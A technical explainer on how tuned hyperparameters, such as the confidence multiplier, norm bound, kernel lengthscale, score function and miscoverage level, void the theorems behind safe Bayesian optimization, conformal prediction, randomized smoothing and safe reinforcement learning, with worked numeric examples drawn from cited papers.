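# How tuned hyperparameters void the guarantees of safe learning methods

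## What a safety guarantee promises and which settings it depends on

A safe learning method is a machine learning procedure with a theorem that limits how often a specified bad outcome can happen, or rules it out, while the method learns or once people rely on its output. Engineers use such methods where ordinary trial and error would do too much harm, such as on robots that can break, in medical diagnosis, and in image recognition that an attacker may try to fool. Each theorem holds only under certain conditions, some of which concern hyperparameters, the settings that a person or an outer search procedure chooses instead of the learning algorithm. These settings also affect how fast and how well the method works, so users have a reason to tune them, but the theorem may not hold for a value that works well.

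### Four families, by example

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of an engineer tuning the controller of a cart that balances a pole upright. The controller has four adjustable numbers, called gains, and each 30-second run with one choice of gains gives one noisy measurement of performance. Bayesian optimization looks for good gains in few runs by building a statistical model of the unknown function that links gains to performance and using it to pick the next trial. Safe Bayesian optimization also requires every trial, not only the final answer, to respect a safety limit such as a maximum overshoot.

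The statistical model is nearly always a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. After each measurement, it gives a best guess and a standard deviation for every choice of gains. The standard deviation is small near gains already tried and grows with distance from them. How fast it grows depends on the kernel, the function that sets how similar the outputs at two inputs should be, and on the kernel's lengthscale, the distance over which that similarity fades. Multiplying the standard deviation by the confidence multiplier, or beta, gives the half-width of a band around the best guess. SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this type, uses the pessimistic edge of the band to decide which gains it may try.

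Software that names the tissue in a microscope image will sometimes be wrong, and a doctor would like to know when to doubt it. Conformal prediction addresses this by returning a set of labels that should contain the right one. In an example from *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025), the set for one colon image holds two of nine tissue types: "normal colon mucosa", which is correct, and "cancer-associated stroma". Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label. The user picks the miscoverage level, alpha, the allowed probability that the set omits the true label.

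The method builds the set from calibration data, which are labeled examples not used in training. A score function measures how badly a label fits an image. The method scores the true label of each calibration example and sorts the scores. With 99 examples and an alpha of 0.1, the 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. The set for a new image contains every label that scores no higher than this threshold. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test examples would not change their joint distribution. Under this assumption, the score of the new image's true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it falls among the lowest 90, and the set contains the true label, at least nine times in ten.

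Certified robustness concerns tampering with a model's input, such as a sticker on a traffic sign that can confuse a self-driving car, the motivating example in Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022). A certificate gives a distance, the certified radius, within which no change to the image can alter the predicted label. For large networks the leading method has been randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) put into its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs an ordinary classifier on each, and returns the most frequent label. The more lopsided the vote and the stronger the noise, the larger the radius. With a radius of 1.0, an attacker could change a single pixel by its full range of 255, or a thousand pixels by 8 each, without altering the label. Smoothing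 works with any classifier because the calculation needs only the classifier's votes, a property that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls model-agnostic.

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives rewards, and learns from them a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Safe reinforcement learning also assigns a cost to harmful outcomes. Suppose each collision of a warehouse robot costs one point and the operator sets a limit of 0.1 points per shift. A constrained policy collects as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost, the average over many shifts, under that limit.

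### The parts of a guarantee

A safety guarantee has four parts: a safety event, a probability together with what it is taken over, a list of assumptions, and the settings it depends on. The first three differ a good deal between families of methods.

| Family | Safety event | What the probability or average is over | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Bayesian optimization | No trial in the run crosses the safety limit | Measurement noise during the run | Some inputs known to be safe at the start; a limit on the function's complexity; well-behaved noise |
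| Conformal prediction | The set contains the true label | The new case and the calibration data together | Exchangeability |
| Randomized smoothing | No change within the radius alters the label | Random noise during certification | The same noise level at every input; nothing about the underlying classifier |
| Safe reinforcement learning with a cost limit | Expected cost stays under the limit | Runs of the policy | Different for each algorithm |

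What a safety guarantee covers tends to be narrower than the everyday meaning of "safe". A robustness certificate shows that a classifier's label is stable, but not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that favors one class with probability 0.75 whatever the input. Every input would receive a certificate, even though the classifier would be useless. They add that an image an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate for the wrong label.

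An expected-cost limit also allows many collisions in a single shift, provided such shifts are rare. A program that has ten collisions in one shift out of a hundred, and none in the rest, still meets a limit of 0.1 per shift. Some researchers therefore want a stricter requirement. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require a safety function to stay above a threshold in every state the program visits, as a rover on Mars would need. Their guarantee relies on the same elements as safe Bayesian optimization: Gaussian processes, a known safe starting area and a confidence multiplier. Reinforcement learning on its own offers weaker guarantees. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees of model-free methods, which learn without a model of the system they control, as "none intrinsic".

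What a user may conclude from the guarantee depends on what its probability is taken over. In safe Bayesian optimization, the unknown function is fixed and only the data are random, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues stress in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). The band must contain the function at every input and every step at once, so the failure probability, delta, applies to whole runs. With a delta of 0.05, an engineer who repeated the entire tuning many times on the same robot could expect the band to fail in at most one run in twenty.

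Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over calibration sets as well as patients, but a hospital normally calibrates once and then treats many patients with the result. Kladny and colleagues tested this on colon images with a target coverage of 90%. When they calibrated on only ten examples, the average over many calibration sets met the target, but 19% of the individual sets gave coverage below 85%. With 200 examples, that shortfall disappeared. The guarantee held and none of its assumptions failed, but a hospital with an unlucky set of ten would still have had worse coverage than it expected.

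For smoothing, the randomness is in the certification procedure. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a certification error level of 0.001, so each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being false. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that security-critical uses need certificates with no chance of being false, and pursues methods that bound how sharply a network's output can change.

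### Which settings may move

Tuning changes the fourth part, the settings. Each setting is free, conditional, or fixed in advance, depending on what a theorem requires of it.

Free settings can take any value without voiding the guarantee. The underlying model in conformal prediction is one example. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that coverage holds even for a model that fits the data very badly, though the resulting sets are large and uninformative. The noise level of a smoothed classifier, sigma, is also free. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues got 67% ordinary accuracy with a sigma of 0.25 and could certify correct labels at radius 0.5 for 49% of images. With a sigma of 1.00, they could certify correct labels at radius 3, but only for 12% of images, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44%. A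 poor choice of sigma lowers accuracy but does not invalidate the certificates.

Conditional settings must satisfy an inequality. The confidence multiplier must be at least as large as the value in the proof, which depends on the norm bound, B. This bound is an assumed upper limit on the unknown function's complexity, measured in the kernel's function space (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS). Any B above the function's true norm is valid, though a very high one makes the algorithm overly conservative. A B below the true norm makes the confidence band too narrow, with no warning, because nobody knows the true norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers cannot currently derive a reliable B from the prior knowledge they normally have.

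For settings that must be fixed in advance, the value matters less than when it is chosen. A conformal score function can be almost anything, provided its designer builds it without looking at the calibration data. Someone who tries fifty score functions on those data and keeps the one with the smallest sets has chosen a function that suits the calibration examples in particular. The new patient's data played no part in that choice, so the new patient's score is no longer equally likely to take each rank among the calibration scores. Similarly, if a user finds the sets too large at an alpha of 0.05 and moves to 0.10, the level depends on the data, and the ordinary theorem covers only a level chosen beforehand. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) does allow the level to depend on the data, but it uses a different theorem, which gives an approximate guarantee in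 terms of the average level.

Whether a safety guarantee depends on a particular setting is determined by the theorem behind it. SafeOpt's guarantee depends on the value of beta. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe describe an alternative, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), whose guarantee instead assumes known limits on the noise and on how steeply the function can change. In LoSBO, beta only steers the search, so users may tune it as they like. Readers therefore need to know which theorem a paper relies on before they can tell what "we set beta to 2" means for safety.

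### Three ways to leave the theorem behind

Practitioners mainly depart from the guarantee's conditions by using a different constant, fitting a setting to the data, or dropping an assumption.

Users usually replace a setting that the guarantee depends on with another constant. Stenger and colleagues report that most practical applications of safe Bayesian optimization set the multiplier beta to a fixed number such as 2 or 3. This is understandable, because the early proofs gave multipliers so large that, as Fiedler and colleagues note, the algorithm may not explore at all, and later proofs involve quantities that are awkward to compute.

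Fitting to the data can invalidate a setting of either restricted kind. The plainest case is tuning a conformal score on the calibration examples. In Bayesian optimization, practitioners usually choose the lengthscale that makes the measurements so far most probable, and choose it again as new ones arrive. But the norm bound B refers to one particular kernel. Changing the lengthscale changes the function space, and the same unknown function has a different norm in the new space, so a B that was large enough before the change may be too small after it. The estimates can also be poor when there are few measurements, as Stenger and colleagues warn, and there are always few early in a run.

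An assumption behind a guarantee can fail even when every setting has an allowed value. Calibration examples from one hospital and patients from another may not be exchangeable, whatever alpha is. Smoothing offers a less obvious case. The proof by Cohen and colleagues uses one sigma for all inputs, but several groups published methods that use less noise near the boundary between two classes and more noise far from it. Each sigma was an allowed value, but the proof did not cover changing sigma from input to input. Súkeník and colleagues showed that these methods lacked formal guarantees, so their certificates were unjustified.

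### A void guarantee and a violation

A guarantee is void when one of its conditions fails, because the theorem then no longer supports any conclusion about the system. A violation is an actual breach of the safety event, such as an unsafe trial, a missed label or a false certificate. A void guarantee does not mean that a violation has occurred, and a violation can also occur when all the conditions hold.

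Violations are routine even when a guarantee is valid. A conformal predictor with an alpha of 0.1, for example, may miss one label in ten without breaking its guarantee. It is also common for a guarantee to be void without visible harm. In *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately used the same data for tuning and calibration, which invalidates the standard coverage theorem, and measured the resulting extra gap in coverage, called the tuning bias. It was negligible for most methods with few parameters to tune and large for two methods with many. Similarly, Stenger and colleagues say that constant multipliers in safe Bayesian optimization often invalidate the theory but may still produce usefully "cautious" behavior.

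Each theorem has the form "if these conditions hold, the system is safe to this degree". The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system can be safe even when they fail. A proof has to cover the worst function or classifier that its assumptions permit, and the one a user has is rarely the worst. Cohen and colleagues describe an extreme case, a classifier that returns the same label for every input. No attack can change that label, so the true radius is infinite. Yet even when 100,000 noisy copies of an input all get the same label, the procedure certifies a radius of only about four times sigma. An attack of size five sigma would fall outside the certificate but still be harmless.

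Even so, a void guarantee gives no assurance of safety, not even a weaker one. The case for safety then rests on whatever tests someone has run, and short tests are weak evidence about rare failures. Even if the trials were independent, a system that fails in almost 6% of them would complete fifty without an incident about one time in twenty.

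## What the proofs require in safe Bayesian optimization

Most safety claims in Bayesian optimization go back to SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). One of their examples is spinal cord therapy, in which a physician looks for the electrical stimulation that best restores movement and must avoid painful stimulation during the search. Many later methods kept SafeOpt's safety argument and changed other parts of the algorithm.

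### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

The user supplies a list of candidate inputs, a safety threshold, and at least one input they know is safe. In the cart-and-pole example, the candidates are combinations of gains. Each has a true score, which the engineer can only measure with noise. SafeOpt looks for the highest score while trying to keep the true score of every trial at or above the threshold. Each round has five steps.

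1. The Gaussian process updates its best guess and standard deviation for every candidate.
2. SafeOpt draws the confidence band and keeps only the part that also lies inside every earlier band, so the band can narrow but never widen.
3. The safe set grows. This step uses a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how steeply the score can change. Suppose the threshold is 0, the band's lower edge at a safe candidate is 0.6, and L is 2 per unit of gain. The score cannot drop below 0 within 0.3 units, so every candidate in that range joins the safe set.
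4. SafeOpt marks two groups inside the safe set. Maximizers are candidates that could still be the best, because their upper edge is at least as high as the highest lower edge. Expanders are candidates where a result as good as the upper edge would let new candidates in.
5. The next trial is the maximizer or expander with the widest band.

The safe set often stays the same for several rounds, until there is enough evidence to expand it. SafeOpt may also never find the best gains overall, since unsafe gains may separate them from the starting set. Sui and colleagues guarantee only a result close to the best that safe steps from the starting set can reach.

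### The event behind the safety theorem

The theorem's safety claim depends on the true function lying inside the band at every candidate in every round. Sui and colleagues use a lemma from earlier work on Gaussian process optimization to show that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ if beta is large enough.

The rest of the argument is deterministic. The starting inputs are safe by assumption. A safe candidate's true score is at least its lower edge, and a neighbor's true score can be lower than the candidate's by at most L times the distance between them. Step 3 admits the neighbor only if its score would still reach the threshold in that worst case. Every new candidate is therefore safe, and the same reasoning applies in the next round.

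If the event fails, an unsafe trial becomes possible but not certain. A function that rises above the band at some distant input is harmless. A lower edge that is too high near the border of the safe set is dangerous. SafeOpt cannot recover from this error because the band never widens, so the lower edge can only rise, and no step removes a candidate from the safe set.

In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tune six gains of an electric motor's controller together. They call the confidence event "the source of the high-probability safety statement" and say explicitly that it depends on the kernel, its hyperparameters, the norm bound and the noise assumptions. Their method can handle several safety limits at once, such as limits on current and voltage, and the event then has to hold for all of the constraint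 functions together.

### Two formulas for beta

A beta of 2 gives about 95% coverage for a single input and a function drawn at random from the Gaussian process, but not for a fixed function at all inputs and in all rounds. The value looks natural because an interval of two standard deviations on each side covers about 95% of a normal distribution.

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved that this value is large enough:

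beta = B + R √( 2 (γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

A second value follows from a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, gave a simpler proof of the underlying bound, which they say researchers had largely overlooked:

beta = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | An upper limit on the true function's norm |
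| R | The size of the noise: its standard deviation if it is normal, or the largest possible error if it is bounded |
| δ | The failure probability for the whole run |
| γ | The maximum information gain: the most that this number of measurements could reveal about the function, at the most informative inputs |
| λ | The noise variance that the user enters into the Gaussian process |
| K | The matrix of kernel similarities between the inputs tried so far |
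| det(I + K/λ) | A determinant (I is the identity matrix) that grows with the number and variety of inputs tried |

Both formulas have two parts because the best guess can be wrong for two reasons. Even if every measurement were exact, the best guess would still be off between measurements, by at most the function's norm times the standard deviation. The first part, B, accounts for this error. The measurements also contain noise, which shifts the best guess. The second part bounds the effect of this noise in all rounds at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

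The Abbasi-Yadkori form is easier to compute because it uses the inputs the algorithm has tried instead of the worst case over all possible inputs. Suppose B is 10, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, λ is 0.01, δ is 0.01, and the kernel gives the function's value at every input a prior standard deviation of 1. Beta is then 14.0 after ten measurements at the same input, and 17.4 after ten measurements at inputs too far apart for their values to be correlated.

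The two formulas also allow different values of λ, so a reported beta is hard to interpret without its λ. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem fixes λ slightly above 1, however small the real noise is, while the Abbasi-Yadkori formula works for any positive λ. In the same example, after one measurement, Chowdhury and Gopalan's beta is 10.3 and the Abbasi-Yadkori beta, with λ at 0.01, is 13.7, yet the larger beta gives the narrower band. A λ near 1 models the measurement as very noisy, so the Gaussian process's standard deviation at the measured input is still 0.71 and the band's half-width there is 7.3. With λ at 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.10 and the half-width is 1.4.

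A user who combined the beta of 10.3 with a λ of 0.01 would have a band that neither theorem supports. Chowdhury and Gopalan set λ to the noise variance in their experiments, which was 1% of the function's range, but those experiments had no safety limit.

The original SafeOpt paper used an older formula, beta = 2B + 300 γ ln³(t/δ), where t is the round number. It also used different conventions, with B as a bound on the squared norm and the square root of beta as the band's multiplier. A norm of 10 therefore means a B of 100, so the multiplier exceeds 14.1 even without the noise term. With that term, the multiplier in this example is about 260 in the first round.

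### A function with norm 10

For a function with norm 10, both of the newer formulas require a beta above 10 even before counting noise, so a beta of 2 is far too small.

A simple example shows why the proof requires so much. A function with a single smooth dip of depth 10, shaped like the kernel turned upside down, has a norm of exactly 10. Before the first measurement, the model predicts 0 everywhere with a standard deviation of 1, so a band with a beta of 2 runs from −2 to 2. If the safety threshold were −3, this band would classify every input as safe, including the bottom of the dip, where the function's value is −10.

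A function with a hundred dips of depth 1, spaced many lengthscales apart, also has a norm of about 10, because the squares of the depths add up to 100. But it never goes much below −1, so the same band easily contains it before any data arrive. Because the two functions have about the same norm, the theorem has to cover both. The condition on beta is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and Sui and colleagues say only that their choice of beta "suffices". A beta of 2 may well be safe for an engineer's particular function, but Fiedler and colleagues found that it often was not safe in simulations with norm-10 functions.

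The noise term alone can also make a beta of 2 too small. If λ equals the true noise variance, the Abbasi-Yadkori formula gives a beta of at least √(2 ln(1/δ)), even with no data and a B of zero, which means the function is zero everywhere. This minimum is more than 2 for any δ below about 13.5%, so a beta of 2 cannot meet the condition at the usual 1% or 5% levels.

### Why engineers cannot supply the norm bound

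Mathematicians understand the norm well. For common kernels, it acts as a kind of energy that heavily penalizes rapid wiggles. Engineers may know how high a machine's score can get or how fast the score changes with gain, but these facts do not limit the norm. A function with ten thousand shallow dips can have the same depth and steepest slope as one with a hundred, but a norm of about 100 instead of 10.

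A score with a sharp corner has no finite norm under the squared exponential kernel, the smooth bell-shaped kernel used in most examples, even if its slope is modest. Such a corner might occur where a motor reaches its maximum torque. On a finite list of candidates, every function has a finite norm under such a kernel, as Sui and colleagues note, but this doesn't provide the numerical bound on the norm that the algorithm requires.

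Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into an upper limit. Measuring the function at a finite set of inputs gives only a lower limit, because a narrow dip between two measured inputs can raise the norm without changing either value. Even this lower limit assumes exact values, and an engineer's measurements are noisy. An engineer also cannot run preliminary tests to find B, because those tests would already have to be safe. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that the problem received little attention because many other kernel methods never use B; their theory only requires the function to belong to the kernel's space.

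A cautious engineer could satisfy the theorem by entering an enormous B, but exploration would stall. Suppose the starting gains have a true score of 1, the threshold is 0, and the noise settings are the same as before. SafeOpt can't add new gains to the safe set until the lower edge at the starting gains rises above 0. With a B of 10, two measurements there are just enough, assuming that their noise averages out. With a B of 1,000, it would take about 10,000 measurements, or about three and a half days of continuous operation at 30 seconds per run.

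An engineer also cannot tell whether 1,000 is excessive. Fiedler and colleagues point out that "very conservative" has no clear meaning for a quantity that nobody can relate to the machine.

### Kernels fitted to the data

With the squared exponential kernel, changing the lengthscale changes a function's norm, and with it the B that the theorem needs. The earlier dip of depth 10, with a single gain and a true lengthscale of 1, has a norm of 10. If the user enters a lengthscale of 1.2 instead, the norm rises to 10.6, and at 1.4 it is 18.9. From about 1.41 upwards, the dip is no longer in the kernel's space over a continuous range of gains, so it has no finite norm and no B is large enough.

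Lengthscales that are too short do less harm than ones that are too long. At a lengthscale of 0.5, the norm is 12.3, and halving the lengthscale multiplies any function's norm by at most 1.41 with one gain and 8 with six.

A lengthscale that is too long also makes the Gaussian process overconfident. One true lengthscale away from an exact measurement, the standard deviation should be 0.80, but it falls to 0.47 if the user doubles the lengthscale. The band gets narrower, although the larger norm requires a wider one.

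Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit the lengthscale to the measurements, can make it too long because the early trials in safe optimization all lie close to the starting gains. If the score changes gently there but drops sharply elsewhere, the fitted lengthscale will tend to be long because the data don't yet include the drop. More flexible kernels have more hyperparameters to fit. The additive kernel of Wang and colleagues has a separate lengthscale and variance for each gain, which makes twelve hyperparameters for a motor with six gains.

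The theorem does not apply to a kernel fitted to the trial data, even if the function's norm under that kernel is safely below B. In the proof, the kernel determines a weight for each measurement's noise, and that weight must be fixed before the noise occurs. The weighted noise is then zero on average, so the errors tend to cancel. Earlier noise may influence which input comes next, so the search can be adaptive. But a kernel that the user refits after each trial depends on the same noise that it weights. The errors then may not cancel as the proof assumes, and the noise term in beta no longer caps their effect.

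Chowdhury and Gopalan's conclusion leaves open the case where the kernel is learned during the run. In one of their experiments, they computed the kernel from five days of temperature readings and tested on the next two days. Using separate data solves the timing problem, but it does not show that the new function's norm is below B.

Some methods for ordinary Bayesian optimization can cope with a wrong kernel, but Fiedler and colleagues concluded that these methods might sample unsafe inputs if used for safe Bayesian optimization. In their own analysis, they keep the kernel fixed and treat adapting it as a separate problem from those of beta and B.

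### The Lipschitz constant and the variants without it

Step 3 of SafeOpt also needs a valid L. In the earlier example, with L set to 2, this step accepted every candidate within 0.3 units of one whose lower edge was 0.6. If the true slope can reach 4, a candidate at that distance could score −0.6. For their synthetic tests, Sui and colleagues estimated L from the slopes of several random functions drawn from the Gaussian process. This gives a plausible value, but another function drawn from the same process could be steeper.

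A valid norm bound B already implies a valid Lipschitz constant L. For a squared exponential kernel with a standard deviation of 1, no slope can exceed B divided by the lengthscale, so the limit is 50 when B is 10 and the lengthscale is 0.2. Such limits tend to be loose, so a user who knows something about the machine would rather enter a smaller L, which must then also be valid.

Sui and colleagues also describe a more direct test that admits any candidate whose own lower edge is at or above the threshold. They state that a version of their theorem holds when a candidate may pass either test, but with a weaker limit on how long the search takes. They add that in practice users can drop L altogether. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a variant without L to tune the controller of a flying robot, and Fiedler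 and colleagues report that this variant became particularly popular in robotics. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* also uses the Gaussian process alone. It criticizes earlier methods for using regularity assumptions that add a "critical hyperparameter".

If beta is valid, the safety guarantee still holds without L, because the confidence event covers every candidate, including those not yet tried. But the decision to admit a candidate then depends entirely on the confidence band at a point where there may be no measurements, and the kernel largely determines the band there. LoSBO instead uses L to decide which candidates are safe, without using the band.

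### The same lemma in safe exploration

A Mars rover can reach a location only by driving through others, and it must be able to get back. Researchers model such problems as Markov decision processes, in which a program moves between states by taking actions. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt to this setting with an algorithm called SafeMDP. It uses the same kind of band to decide which states are safe, then checks that the rover can reach a state and return from it through safe states. Their theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state on the rover's path is safe. The proof relies on the same lemma as SafeOpt's, with the same formula for beta.

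An error in the confidence band can do more harm in SafeMDP. SafeMDP takes a measurement when the rover reaches its target, but the rover may cross many unmeasured states on the way, and each of them has to be safe. SafeMDP uses the same safe set to check that the rover can get back, so one wrongly admitted state can lead it to accept a target with no safe way back.

In their Mars simulation, Turchetta and colleagues fixed beta at 2, dropped L from the safety test, and tuned the kernel, which they say was necessary for both safety and good exploration. They say they chose this beta for safety in each iteration, not over the whole run. The theorem therefore does not cover the simulation, even though the rover stayed safe.

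Wachi and Sui, whose method also learns the rewards, took their beta from Chowdhury and Gopalan instead. This mixes two conventions, because their band uses the square root of beta, as in SafeOpt, while Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem uses beta itself. Wachi and Sui's lemma assumes that B is the square of the norm. In the norm-10 example, that B gives a multiplier of 10.0 after one measurement, but the theorem requires 10.3. A user who entered the norm itself as B would get only 3.2.

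## What the proofs require in conformal prediction

The proof for conformal prediction uses only the order of the scores, not their sizes, so the user never has to supply a constant that nobody can know, such as the norm bound. The guarantee depends on when the user chose the score function, the miscoverage level and the calibration data, and on what they had seen by then.

### The rank argument

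Suppose a user has n calibration examples and one new example with an unknown label. The proof that the new example's prediction set is likely to contain the true label has five steps.

1. Apply the score function to every calibration example and to the new input paired with its true label. This gives n + 1 scores. The user cannot compute the last one, but it has a definite value.
2. The n + 1 examples are exchangeable and the same function scores them all, so the scores are exchangeable too.
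3. If no two scores are equal, the new score has the same chance, 1/(n + 1), of taking each rank.
4. Let k be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The threshold is the kth smallest calibration score, and the new score is at or below it exactly when its rank is k or lower.
5. This happens with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

Ties can only raise the coverage. If k is n + 1, which happens with eight or fewer examples at an alpha of 0.1, the set must include every label. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines the threshold this way.

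The "n + 1" in step 4 is easy to omit because the plain 90th percentile of the calibration scores looks equivalent. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) uses the plain percentile and gives its coverage as n(1 − α), rounded up and then divided by n + 1. With ten calibration examples and an alpha of 0.1, that is 9/11, or 82%, while the corrected threshold gives 10/11, or 91%. With 1,000 examples, the difference is only 0.1 percentage points.

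Only step 2 needs a score function chosen without the calibration data. If the function was already fixed, swapping the new example with a calibration example just swaps their two scores. If the user built the function from the calibration data, the swap would have led to a different function, and all n + 1 scores could change. In *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation*, Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026) allow the score to depend on the training data and a separate tuning set, but not on the calibration data. Their coverage theorem then holds for any collection of candidate scores, even an infinite one.

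When step 2 fails, coverage can fall as low as zero. Suppose the score is 0 for every image and label pair in the calibration data and 1 for every other pair. All the calibration scores are 0, so the threshold is 0. Every label of a new image scores 1, so its prediction set is empty.

The table shows how five less extreme changes affect a guarantee with an alpha of 0.1. The figures for tuning and for retried splits assume independent examples, a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability.

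| Change | Original guarantee | What a proof still gives |
|---|---|---|
| Using 1,000 calibration examples to pick one of 100 preset scores | Void | Coverage of at least 83.9% |
| Taking the smallest of ten sets for each input | Void | Nothing; coverage can be zero |
| Choosing alpha after seeing the sets | Void | Coverage at the loosest level the user allowed in advance, if there was one |
| Keeping the best of 20 random splits, each with 100 calibration examples | Void | Coverage of at least 74% |
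| Changing the step size in adaptive conformal inference before a run | Holds | A long-run error bound that loosens as the step size shrinks |

### Tuning the score on the calibration data

Users have good reason to tune the score. Angelopoulos and colleagues call its choice the most important decision in applying conformal prediction.

In *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction*, Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021) analyze the most direct way of doing this. Their first algorithm trains K models on one part of the data, uses the other part to calculate a conformal threshold for each, and keeps the model with the smallest sets on average. Each model's sets would have valid coverage if the user had picked that model in advance. Adding up the K chances of a miss gives a crude lower bound on coverage of 1 − Kα, which is zero for ten models and an α of 0.1.

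A better bound comes from asking how far the calibration data can mislead anyone about any of the candidates. For one candidate, compare the share of calibration scores at or below some threshold with the true probability that a new score falls there. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the probability that these two numbers differ by more than x at any threshold to 2 exp(−2nx²). For K candidates, the probability that it happens for at least one is at most K times as large, or 2K exp(−2nx²). This limit drops below 1 when x passes

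√( ln(2K) / (2n) )

and then falls rapidly, so the largest gap is on average at most slightly bigger than this. Whichever candidate the user picks, its threshold covers the required share of the calibration examples, and its true coverage differs from that share by no more than the largest gap. The way the user picks doesn't matter.

Zeng and colleagues use this argument to bound the tuning bias. To allow for the rare larger gaps, they add a second term, 1/√(2n ln(2K)). With 100 candidates and 1,000 calibration examples, the two terms are 0.051 and 0.010. Yang and Kuchibhotla's version, which differs slightly in its constants, guarantees coverage of at least 83.9% for a target of 90%. They also prove that, with probability 95%, the coverage for the user's particular calibration set is at least 83.7%.

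The number of candidates matters much less than the amount of data. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the main term only from 0.051 to 0.070, but cutting the calibration data from 1,000 examples to 100 raises it to 0.163.

These figures apply only if the user listed all the candidates before looking at the calibration data. People often try one score and use the result to choose the next. Suppose someone tries fifty scores this way, and each result leads to one of two follow-ups. They evaluate only fifty functions, but they could have evaluated any of about 2⁵⁰, and the proof has to cover all of them. With 1,000 examples, the main term is then 0.133, compared with 0.048 for a fixed list of fifty. If nobody can say what the follow-ups would have been, K is unknown and the formula can't be used.

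Many tuning methods adjust continuous parameters, so they have infinitely many candidates. For d parameters and n examples, Zeng and colleagues give a bound of C√((d + 1)/n), where C is an unspecified constant. Vector scaling adjusts two parameters per class, so it has 200 parameters with 100 classes. With 1,000 examples, the square root is 0.45, so the bound is of little use unless C is small.

Zeng and colleagues state this bound for any family with d parameters, but the number of parameters alone does not limit how closely a family can fit the data. Suppose the score is sin(λr), where r is the prediction error and λ is the only parameter. For almost any finite list of errors, some large λ makes all the sines close to −1. The threshold is then also close to −1, and the prediction set consists of thin slices that almost never contain a new true value. The bound therefore needs a further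 condition that rules out such families.

Some tuning does no harm. If an adjustment leaves all possible scores in the same order, it cannot change any prediction set. Zeng and colleagues prove that with two classes, the tuning bias is zero for temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw outputs by one number. In their experiments, the bias was usually far smaller than the bounds allow.

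### Taking the smallest set for each input

Yang and Kuchibhotla's algorithm picks one model and uses it for every future input. A user with several conformal predictors might prefer to compare their sets for each new input and report the smallest. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is much more dangerous.

In one of their examples, each predictor ignores the input. It returns every possible label with probability 0.9 and an empty set with probability 0.1, so it has exactly 90% coverage. With ten independent predictors of this kind, the smallest set contains the true label only when none of the ten sets is empty, which has probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

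A user would notice an empty set and probably ignore it. But the calculation is the same if the predictors return a single wrong label, which looks like a confident answer. An overconfident model can do this on real data by giving small sets on inputs where it is wrong.

Coverage can be lower still if the predictors fail at different times. In another example from Hegazy and colleagues, exactly one predictor, chosen at random, returns an empty set for each input. With ten predictors, each again has 90% coverage, but the smallest set is always empty, so selecting it gives 0% coverage. This exactly matches the crude bound of 1 − Kα, which is very pessimistic for Yang and Kuchibhotla's algorithm.

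More calibration data would not restore the coverage lost by choosing a model separately for each input. In both examples from Hegazy and colleagues, every predictor has exactly the coverage it should, and the loss comes entirely from that choice. When a user picks one model for all inputs, the loss comes from errors in estimating the thresholds, which shrink as the data grow. A user who doesn't know more about how the predictors' mistakes are related can keep 90% coverage by giving each of the ten sets a miscoverage level of 0.01, but this makes the sets larger.

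### Choosing alpha after seeing the sets

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction*, describe a physician who asks for 99% coverage and gets a list of seven possible diagnoses. She switches to 98% because that list would have only three, which is far more useful. They compare this switch to p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps changing an analysis until the result looks significant.

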